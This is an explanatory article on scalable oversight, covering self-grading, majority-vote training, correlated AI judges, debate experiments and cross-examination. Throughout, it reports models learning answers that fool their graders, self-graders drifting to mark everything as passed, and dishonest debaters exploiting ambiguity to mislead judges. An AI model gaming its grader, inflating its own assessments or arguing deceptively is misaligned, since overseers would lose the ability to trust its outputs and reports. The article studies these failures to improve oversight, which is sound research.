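Misleading replies caused about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes. For example, a judge asked whether the text stated that one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment but didn't mention whether anyone disputed it, and the reply was "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable. About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes came from checking a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusting that debater's whole argument. More careful replies might prevent the first kind of mistake, but the judge would still have to work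 out how much a confirmed statement matters to the question.

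## When the graded model has the same tools and abilities as its grader

A tool helps a grader less when the graded model can use it first. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 of them wrong. The grader has a test that catches 24 of the wrong answers and never rejects a right one. The grader accepts the other 76 answers, of which 70 (92%) are right.

Now suppose the model can run the same test before it submits anything. It might find and fix the errors in the 24 failing answers, which makes 94 answers right, or it might just keep changing those answers until they pass, which leaves 70 right. All 100 answers pass the test in both cases, so the grader learns nothing from it. In the first case the test is still useful, because the model used it to raise its accuracy from 70% to 94% before the grader saw the answers.

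The grader needs a test that the model hasn't used. Suppose the new test is weaker and catches only half of all wrong answers, including half of those that pass the old test, but, like the old test, never rejects a right answer.

| | Model has no test | Model repairs failures | Model changes failures until they pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 94 | 70 |
| Pass the old test | 76 | 100 | 100 |
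| Pass both tests | 73 | 97 | 85 |
| Share of those that are right | 96% | 97% | 82% |

The grader can now tell the repaired answers from the disguised ones. The new test rejects 3 repaired answers or 15 disguised ones. Since it catches half of all wrong answers, the actual number wrong is 6 or 30. But if the new test missed the same wrong answers as the old one, it would reject nothing, and the two sets would look equally good.

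### A model that grades its own answers

A model that grades itself is the limiting case, since the grader knows nothing that the model doesn't. Developers are interested in self-grading because it needs neither people nor answer keys. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested it on grade-school maths problems with Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems.
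2. The same model judged each answer without a reference.
3. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and the process ran a second time.

On 1,319 other problems, the share of its own answers that the model accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%. Its accuracy, which Zhou measured against an answer key that the judge never saw, went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The answers had become more convincing. Zhou had the model from before training judge a sample of the wrong answers, and the share it accepted rose from 65% to 89%. Because this judge stayed the same, the increase must have come from changes in the answers. In a control experiment, Zhou used the same training method but rewarded exact matches with the answer key. Accuracy rose by three points and the judge's scores did not become inflated, which is good evidence that self-grading caused the problem.

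Zhou deliberately lowered the model's accuracy by making it answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. The pass rate can exceed the accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, which happens when the grader accepts all of them. When the models could reason and got 76–88% of the problems right, the pass rate was only 9 to 13 points above the accuracy. Self-grading is therefore most dangerous on tasks that the model usually gets wrong. Inflation isn't certain even on those tasks. With Gemma-3-12B as both model and grader, it appeared in three of five runs.

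The answers that fooled Qwen3-4B also fooled other judges:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

Zhou then used the unanimous verdict of three judges as the training reward. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not improve.

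### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found a much better defence, which is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was instructed to recompute the answer and reject it when in doubt. It could see the model's answer in both cases. Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, meaning that the model's answer influences the judge's own calculation unless the judge has already committed to a result.

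A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false positive rate therefore can't be higher than its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. The judge that accepted 72% of wrong answers can't have been checking independently, whatever its instructions were.

But the judge in this experiment had a large advantage in computation, even though it had the same parameters as the model. The judge solved 93% of the problems when it worked them out, while the model, with its reasoning suppressed, solved about 20%. Committing to an answer first made the judge use that advantage.

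Zhou's programming experiment is a fairer test of equals. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then chose among them by its own judgement. Compared with taking a single program, this raised the share that worked only from 27% to 29%, while the judge's overestimate of that share grew from 20 to 59 points. Having the judge commit to its own solution first made the overestimate slightly worse, at 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. The same step reduced the overestimate of a larger judge, Qwen3-8B, from 38 to 23 points.

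### When the grader changes along with the model

A model that grades itself can also raise its scores by becoming a more lenient grader. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Soft-SVeRL*, using Cohere's language model Command R7B. The model responded to instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points and mentioning Paris, and then marked each requirement as met or not met. Training updated a single set of parameters that the model used for both responding and grading.

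After 400 training steps, the model's score on IFEval, a test that checks such requirements with fixed rules, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. The model had drifted towards marking every requirement as met, which Dash and colleagues call "always-yes collapse". They give two reasons. As a grader, the model is likely to be overconfident about the responses it is most likely to generate. And training that raises the average score does not favour better responses over more generous marking.

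Separating the grader from the model removes the second problem. When Dash and colleagues used a fixed copy of the original model as the grader, training neither helped nor hurt, and the score after 200 steps was 73.8%. With the same checklists, the score reached 82.4% with a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-20B, and 84.0% with GPT-OSS-120B.

They also stabilised the version with shared parameters by training the model on labelled examples of correct marking and on its own recent verdicts, taking eight verdicts on each requirement, and penalising "yes" verdicts on responses that had failed overall. This raised the IFEval score to 77.0% after 100 steps. The labelled examples came from outside the model, so this modest success isn't evidence that a model can keep its own marking accurate without help.

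### Grading by majority vote

A model can also grade itself without judging anything. It answers the same question many times, and training rewards whichever answer is most common. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) shows why this strengthens whatever the model already tends to say. If the most common answer has probability p, training on that reward until it has its full effect gives a new probability of

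p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p),

where k is greater than 1 and depends on the training settings. If k is 2, the odds of the most common answer double each round, and its probability goes from 40% to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91%. The formula is the same for a wrong answer as for a right one. (Real training steps go only part of the way.)

The same study compared five rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself. All of them helped at first and then made the model worse, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run in which a small Qwen model learned to give the same answer almost every time, while its accuracy on competition problems fell to zero.

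The early improvement is harder to explain than the collapse. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in four of ten attempts and a different wrong answer in each of the other six. Majority voting wrongly rewards the four matching attempts but correctly gives the other six no reward, so six of the ten rewards are correct.

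Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) add another reason in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step combines many problems, and a problem's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Wrong rewards therefore do little damage if they push the model in unrelated directions, because they mostly cancel out. Wilson and colleagues tested this by reversing some of the correct rewards and comparing the direction of the resulting update with that of the correct one, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the figure at about 1. Reversing 20% by a rule based on answer length lowered it to 0.29, and reversing 31% that way lowered it to −0.13.

 

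One reward rule withheld the reward from the longest right answers and gave it to the shortest wrong ones, so every error pushed the model towards shorter answers. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports a similar result for collapse itself. In a small model, removing the direction shared by all the problems prevented collapse, and adding it back caused collapse. A judge that favors tidy-looking answers makes the same kind of error on every question, whereas errors in a vote vary more between questions.

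Training on answers chosen by vote improved the model less than training on the true answers. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, 20 steps of training with voting raised the accuracy of the model's most common answer from 74.7% to 77.2% on a set of test problems. Training on the true answers raised it to 84.5%.

### How much outside checking prevents collapse

A developer who can't afford an answer key for every problem might buy answers for some. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, used answer keys for 20% of the problems and majority votes for others. The table gives average scores on six sets of maths problems.

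| Source of the training answers | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes, with true answers for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Votes, with true answers for a chosen 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

True answers for a random 20% of the problems made almost no difference and didn't prevent collapse. The successful method used small classifiers to predict where the vote was wrong and where a correction would change training most. It obtained true answers for those problems, kept the votes that were probably right, and discarded the rest. Discarding bad votes matters, since models trained only on the random 20% did better than models that also trained on votes for the other 80%.

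A proof checker can also provide the outside check. In *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the model chooses an answer by voting across its attempts, and the attempts that gave that answer earn the reward only if another system can prove it in Lean. If that system finds no proof, the method penalises the most common answer and spreads a small reward among the other answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, one model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, against 35.56 when trained on true answers.

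Even a poor check can help if its mistakes differ from the model's. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to votes that a tool-based check supports. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25–39% of the answers this check accepted were right. Weighting votes by it still beat plain voting in all 15 comparisons, but using it to throw out votes entirely did harm.

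A little outside checking is not always enough. Gupta and Joshi also describe experiments with a faulty grader whose mistakes the model could learn to trigger. In experiments where those mistakes had stopped the model from improving, using a trusted grader at every tenth step let it keep learning, though more slowly. In experiments where they had made its accuracy collapse, preventing the collapse took a trusted grader at every second step.

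### Shared blind spots

Zhou's panel of three judges failed partly because the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers. *Nine judges* is a more extreme example.

 In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models judged 1,000 items. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. A developer who trusted unanimous verdicts would have missed every one of those.

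Choosing judges from different companies may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find a difference when it used one model's answers as the key for grading others. The grading model overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, most of all those from its own family, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underestimated models more accurate than itself. A judge from a different family is probably a sensible default, but a developer should measure how often the two models make the same mistakes.

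Some of the apparent overlap in errors may come from the human labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of automatic judge, but could not rule out that disagreement among the human raters caused part of the correlation.

Models also tend to favour their own answers, a bias called self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found it in every judge it tested on medical answers. Two Qwen models wrote the weakest answers and ranked them above only 30% and 19% of competing answers, but the other judges ranked them even lower. The size of the bias depends on the measure. Terra, a GPT judge, inflated its own scores less than any other judge, yet ranked its own answers above 94% of competing answers.

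A model may rank its own answer highly because it is biased or because the answer really is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier work that uses tasks with checkable answers to distinguish the two. But when a model grades itself in training, even a preference that doesn't come from bias is a problem if it extends to the model's mistakes.

### What a level grader can still use

A grader that is no more capable than the model can check an answer by attempting the question afresh and comparing results. Suppose the model and the grader each get 60% of questions right, independently of each other, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer one time in ten. They agree on the right answer 36% of the time and on a wrong one 1.6% of the time. If the grader accepts only answers that match its own, 96% of the accepted answers are right, although it also rejects 40% of the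 right ones. If their wrong answers match half the time instead, 82% of the accepted answers are right. If the two always give the same answer, the grader accepts everything and only 60% are right. The benefit also shrinks if the model has already made several attempts and submitted its most common answer.

Narrower questions can also help. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on tasks such as recognising sentiment or humour in video clips. The grader was an unchanging copy of the same model. For each pair of competing answers, it wrote small tests that would favour one over the other. For example, if "Nice job" might be praise or sarcasm, one test might be whether the speaker's tone fits the words. The grader then checked the tests against the clip and added up the results.

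When the copy's direct judgement favoured a wrong answer, the tests reversed that preference in 43% of cases for humour and 50% for sentiment. These figures don't count right judgements that the tests may have reversed, but the training results suggest that the method helped overall. On a benchmark about respecting users' stated preferences, it raised the model's score from 44.7% to 75.4%, while training on the copy's direct judgements raised it only to 46.7%. In single runs on this benchmark, the model reached 77.8% when trained with new tests for its latest answers, but only 46.6% with the original tests.

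The grader can also use a different model, which helps more the fewer mistakes it shares with the graded model. In Zhou's experiment, Llama accepted far fewer of the wrong answers than Qwen3-4B did, but still accepted more than half.

Finally, the grader can choose its checks at random after the model has submitted its answer, as in the matrix test described earlier. The model may have all the same tests, but it can't prepare only for the ones it will face. This reduces the work of checking but doesn't improve the tests. The six wrong answers in the example at the start of this section will pass the old test whenever the grader runs it.

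## Debate as a way to lend a judge what it lacks

A judge with no advantage over the model it grades can get one from another model. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two copies of a model argue for different answers before a judge, who picks the winner. Each copy earns a reward when the judge chooses its answer, so it gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

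Debate is a direct response to the informed oversight problem. If a model copies an essay from a library that the judge has no time to read, a second copy of the model, debating against the first, has access to the same library. It can cite the book and page, so the judge only has to check the passage. The judge still has much less information than either copy, but the second has an incentive to reveal what the judge needs.

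An opponent can help even when a true claim has no short proof. Suppose a model claims that a road map has no round trip that visits every town exactly once. If the claim is false, a good enough opponent can produce such a round trip, and the judge can quickly check it. If the opponent produces nothing, that is evidence for the claim, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the opponent was to find a round trip if one existed. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that with perfect players and enough turns, a fast judge could settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. This result is related to the interactive proofs described earlier.

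Real debaters and judges aren't perfect, so the proposal depends on the assumptions that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one and that the judge can follow the refutation. In most of the experiments below, the researchers told the models what to argue and measured how often the judge was right, without training the models on the judge's verdicts.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge may ask it questions. Researchers often assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, to imitate the worst case of training on human approval. This makes consultancy easy to beat, because a judge who always trusts the consultant will be right only half the time, while a judge in a debate always hears someone defend the right answer. Comparing debate with the judge working alone is a harder test.

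### When the judge lacks information

Early experiments, with models that are now old, hid a text from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens that only the debaters could read. The AI judges were otherwise about as capable as the debaters. The debaters could quote from the stories, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text.

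| What the judge had | AI judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two possible answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge that read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate made up for most of what the judge that hadn't read it was missing. The verified quotations probably helped a great deal, because a debater could choose them selectively but couldn't invent them, and the judge could see that a quotation contradicted an answer without understanding the whole story.

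Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating 16 versions of each argument and having a model that hadn't read the story pick the most convincing. They ranked debaters with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. In consultancy, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

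How much of this comes from the debaters answering each other? Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated the possible causes, using the same kind of hidden story:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Speeches for one answer | 68% |
| Speeches for each answer separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
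| Speeches for both answers together, written without seeing each other | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side saw the other's opening speech before replying | 77% |

At most two of the nine points between the top and bottom rows can come from rebuttal. Single-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, gave equally accurate verdicts. The judge mostly benefited from seeing the best evidence for both answers side by side.

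Unlike the other experiments here, this one trained the debaters. Training Llama-3-8B to win debates in front of a GPT-4-Turbo judge raised the judge's accuracy by four points, although nobody rewarded the debaters for being right. After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story. Training consultants to persuade the same judge didn't make the judge more accurate. By the end of training, 98% of the quoted material in a consultant's second speech repeated material from its first.

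A 2026 experiment used pictures instead of a story. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only 4 of a picture's 36 cells, and programs that saw the whole picture chose which cells to reveal. On handwritten digits, the judge was right about 61% of the time with four random cells and could reach 99% with helpfully chosen ones. In consultancy, one program named the class it could make look most convincing and chose all four cells. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four to undermine the claim.

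At first the judge had learned only from random cells. As the researchers let the consultant search harder for convincing cells, the judge's accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points, depending on the set of pictures. With an opponent, accuracy ended between 4 points below and 2 points above its starting level. But debate was never more than about 3 points better than averaging the judge's verdicts over random cells, which requires no debaters.

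The researchers then trained the judge on the cells that the programs actually chose, and showed it which class the first program had claimed. Consultancy now reached 94.4% on the digits and the best form of debate 94.1%. So the opponent had helped mainly by making up for the judge's mistake of treating hand-picked evidence as if it were random. This may not carry over to longer questions, since random cells of a picture usually point to the right digit, while random lines from a story seldom contain the answer to a question about its plot.

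### When the judge lacks ability

Hiding a text is an artificial way to make a judge weaker. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared this with differences in ability between judge and debaters, using nine sets of questions and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. In three sets, the judge could not see an article that the debaters could. In the other six, which included maths, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

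Debate beat consultancy throughout, and it beat the unaided judge on the sets with a hidden article, except when the weakest model was judging. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the comparison with the unaided judge depended on which model was judging:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest, did better alone than after a debate.
- GPT-3.5 did slightly better after a debate.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference.
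- Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, did worse after a debate.

More persuasive debaters didn't help much on these questions either, though they raised accuracy when the article was hidden. This makes sense if the judge needs the debaters mainly for facts. A judge can accept a verified quotation without special skill, but it can check a step in a mathematical argument only if it understands it. Another reason, Kenton and colleagues suggest, is that developers train models to answer questions directly, so judging a debate is unfamiliar to them. Training models to judge debates might therefore help.

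The results look better for debate when the model chooses its own answer, as it would in practice. A consultant convinced the judge about as often when its answer was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued for the other answer, the judge caught wrong answers much more often, but also rejected right ones somewhat more often. This is probably a good trade for training, because approving mistakes the model believes would reinforce them.

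*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested debate under harder conditions, using 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, averaged 19.6% accuracy on their own. They averaged 49.2% after a debate and 57.0% after reading independent arguments from the two models.

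That improvement over 19.6% seems to come from the debates having already narrowed the choice to two answers. A judge picking between them at random would have scored 50%, so the arguments themselves seem to have added nothing on average. Independent arguments did better, perhaps because such weak judges found five turns of dispute hard to follow.

Jiang and colleagues propose letting the two models cooperate. The models look for the crux of their disagreement, the premise or step that divides them, and either may adopt the other's answer. Judges then averaged 62.1% accuracy. But the models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer almost every time, so the models were settling the question themselves. Always believing the more accurate model in each pair would have scored 64.6%. The method also assumes that both models are honestly looking for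 the truth, which is what an overseer would most like to check. In a further comparison with more capable judges, ordinary debate scored about three points higher than cooperation.

### When the judge lacks tools

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, who gave a calculator to the debaters but not the judge, think accuracy is the wrong way to compare these methods. If a model chooses its own answer and is usually honest, a judge that accepts whatever answer the model argues for will usually be right without providing any oversight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, chose to argue for the right answer to school maths problems more than 90% of the time.

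They propose measuring how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge gives the right answer after a model has argued for it, and p₀ the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after a model has argued for that one instead. The agent score difference is

ln p₁ − ln p₀.

If the judge believes the honest model with probability 0.8 and the dishonest one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is about 0.29. A positive difference means that a model does better by being honest. For a judge that believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, however accurate the judge is. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1 because they come from separate conversations.

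The experiment used 100 school maths problems, GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and a squared-error version of the measure that runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format. When the judge answered alone and the model was scored by how far the judge already agreed with it, the result was 1.24. When the judge heard one argument without asking questions, it was 1.23. Consultancy, in which the judge did ask questions, scored only 0.28 to 0.37, so the conversations seem to have made this judge easier to mislead.

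This is modest evidence for debate, but it reveals little about tools. Only two of the five groups of debaters had a calculator, and the published results combine all five. The researchers also wanted the wrong answers to contain conceptual errors rather than arithmetic slips, because they expected a debater with a calculator to avoid such slips. A calculator can't show that somebody has misread "four more than last time", so it would rarely have decided a debate. In debate, the models that were better at persuading the judge also gained more from arguing for the truth, which is a more encouraging result than Kenton's.

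### A critic that is better than the judge

The 2024 experiments suggested that debate works when it gives the judge new facts but does little when the judge can already see everything. Work from 2026 shows that it can help even then, under conditions a developer can measure beforehand.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose an answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A second copy acted as critic and decided for itself whether the answer was right. Both argued their case, and a weaker model from the same family gave the verdict. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. Their later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added maths problems.

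They scored the judges with macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for right answers and one for wrong answers. F1 for right answers is twice the number of right answers accepted, divided by the number of right answers plus the number of accepted answers. F1 for wrong answers is calculated the same way, using rejections. If 60 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts all 100 has an F1 of 0.75 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.375 even though 60% of its verdicts are correct.

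| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
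| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as successes because debate clearly beat consultancy in them. One of the five, the maths row for gpt-oss, is doubtful. The judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.750 when it read only the answer, so debate beat consultancy there only because the consultant's explanations made the judge worse. In the other four rows, debate clearly beat both consultancy and reading only the answer.

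On code and logic, the successful judges improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong answers. Their false positive rate was 7 to 10 points lower than with consultancy, while they rejected about as many right answers. A single critique helped as much as a full debate, consistent with Arnesen's finding that rebuttals add little. On code, replacing the critic with a model that defended its own answer did not reliably help, so the benefit didn't come just from giving the judge more to read.

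In the original five pairings on code and logic, debate succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The critic had no such lead with gpt-oss and almost none with the weaker Qwen pair. In every pairing, including the failures, the critic was much better at checking answers than at solving problems, so that advantage alone was not enough.

The judge also had to check what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. The three successful judges did so in at least 78% of cases in every format, with or without a critic. The share fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate for gpt-oss-20B, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. These two judges tended to summarise what each side had said and then choose. Both conditions failed in the same two of the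 five pairings, so these results don't establish which condition matters more.

A change of judge gives more direct evidence for the first condition. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge on code with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, the gain from debate over consultancy shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points. Debate hardly changed, but the stronger judge was much better without a critic. It still gained a little from one, so a second look can be worth something even between equals. (The 14-point figure is itself sensitive to the judge's instructions. With simpler ones it was 7.3.)

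A judge that relies on a critic can also adopt the critic's mistakes. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, roughly the share of cases that it labelled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from the difficulty of the questions, since critics make more mistakes on hard ones. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often simply accepted the critic's view, despite instructions to check for itself. This is hard to reconcile with the high rate of checking in the reviewed verdicts, unless much of that checking consisted of confirming what the critic had already said. The critic and judge also came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may have shared blind spots.

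A commenter on the post called this setup "a scaffolded grader", an ordinary grader with some helpful steps added, rather than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it isn't adversarial. Their critic model was free to agree with the proposer, and neither model was trying to deceive anyone. The experiment shows that a good second opinion helps a weaker judge, but it doesn't test the central claim of the 2018 proposal, that competition makes lying a losing strategy. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate merely because judges accept more answers in consultancy. When the researchers recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is zero for any judge that guesses, all five successes remained.

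### People and AI models as judges

Human and AI judges know different things, and this seems to affect what they gain from a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had to defend the statement the researchers assigned to it.

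About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will probably also be wrong about what American policy on them was in the 1970s. The AI judges in this table had no such beliefs planted in them:

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
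| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |

Only the changes for people, Gemma and GPT-5.2 are statistically significant. The paper's title is a little too strong, since one of the AI judges did improve. All the AI judges except Gemma were far more accurate than the people, both before and after the debate, so the title isn't a reason to prefer human judges.

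The human result is encouraging but smaller than it looks. People in the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that merely shook their confidence in a false belief would have raised their accuracy. Accuracy in the consultancy group barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%, but that group had started ten points higher. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

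Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps more when it gives the judge new information than when it has to change the judge's belief. The AI judges' training data probably included the relevant facts, so the debates gave them little new information. To test the effect of beliefs, the researchers told some AI judges to start with a false view of the topic, but to revise it if the debate gave them good enough reasons. With these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after the debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. It is hard to tell whether a judge that keeps the false view is resistant to argument or just following its instructions.

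For debate to help, the judge may also need to be weaker than the debaters, but not by too much. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to learn much from them, and Gemma may have been too weak to assess their arguments. Kenton's judges showed a similar pattern, as the weakest judge and the one equal to the debaters both did worse after debates. People are hard to rank against models in this way, because they can lack a fact that a small model knows and still be better at following an argument.

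Combining several judges helped people more than it helped models. When small groups of people voted after reading a debate, with confident votes counting for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting them discuss the debate added nothing. For AI judges, voting did not significantly improve accuracy, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

Discussion among copies of the same model could favour the wrong answer. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one 18% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, lone judges gave up the right answer 19% of the time and switched to it 26% of the time. The reversal could be due to chance in panels of three, but it was larger and statistically clear in panels of seven.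 In the mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

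## Cross-examination and arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can survive a strong objection by changing what its words mean. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues found in *Writeup* (2020) that this happened often when people who understood a tricky physics problem debated it before judges who didn't. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In free-form debates, even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour were unreliable, because the dishonest debater dodged questions and steered away from the weak parts of its case.

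The researchers then made the debaters split their arguments into short claims and pick one to argue about in the next round, until the judge had only a narrow claim to decide. But short claims are often ambiguous, which gave the dishonest debater another way to avoid being caught.

### Questioning a copy

One of their examples is about counting primes. A debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but only 7 is left. So the debater waits to see which part its opponent attacks, then picks the meaning that makes that part true.

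Cross-examination prevents this. The opponent may question a copy of the debater taken just after the debater made the statement. Here the opponent asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using <, > and =. The copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The opponent then challenges the claim that there are two such primes and quotes the reply to the judge. If the copy had included 5, the opponent would have challenged the addition instead.

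This works even if the opponent is no more capable than the debater, because the opponent controls what the copy sees. The copy has not seen the later exchange, so it can't choose the meaning that protects whichever part of the argument is being challenged. With a language model, this is easy to arrange by running the same model again without the later messages.

The rules let the opponent ask a question about ten times and quote any of the answers. If the copy chooses between two meanings at random, there is only a 1 in 512 chance that all ten answers agree, so the opponent can almost always show the judge a contradiction. But the rule also disadvantages an honest debater that sometimes misspeaks. If one answer in 20 is a slip, ten answers will include at least one 40% of the time.

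The physics debates had messier ambiguities. One was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, the ice may displace more water without the total increasing. If it means the ice and the air, the claim that it sinks is wrong, because the air escapes. The opponent can find out which step to attack by asking a copy of the debater which meaning was intended.

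Barnes and colleagues also proved that, with perfect players, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are far too long for anyone to write out. Their practical evidence was informal. They found cross-examination promising in several debates, but nobody can copy a human debater, so the researchers had to rely on the players' good faith or on substitutes such as a teammate who had not seen the later rounds. They also worried that training might never settle on stable strategies. A debater would want to be unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of itself, while giving the same answers as its other copies. They suspected that this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that both sides would want to keep.

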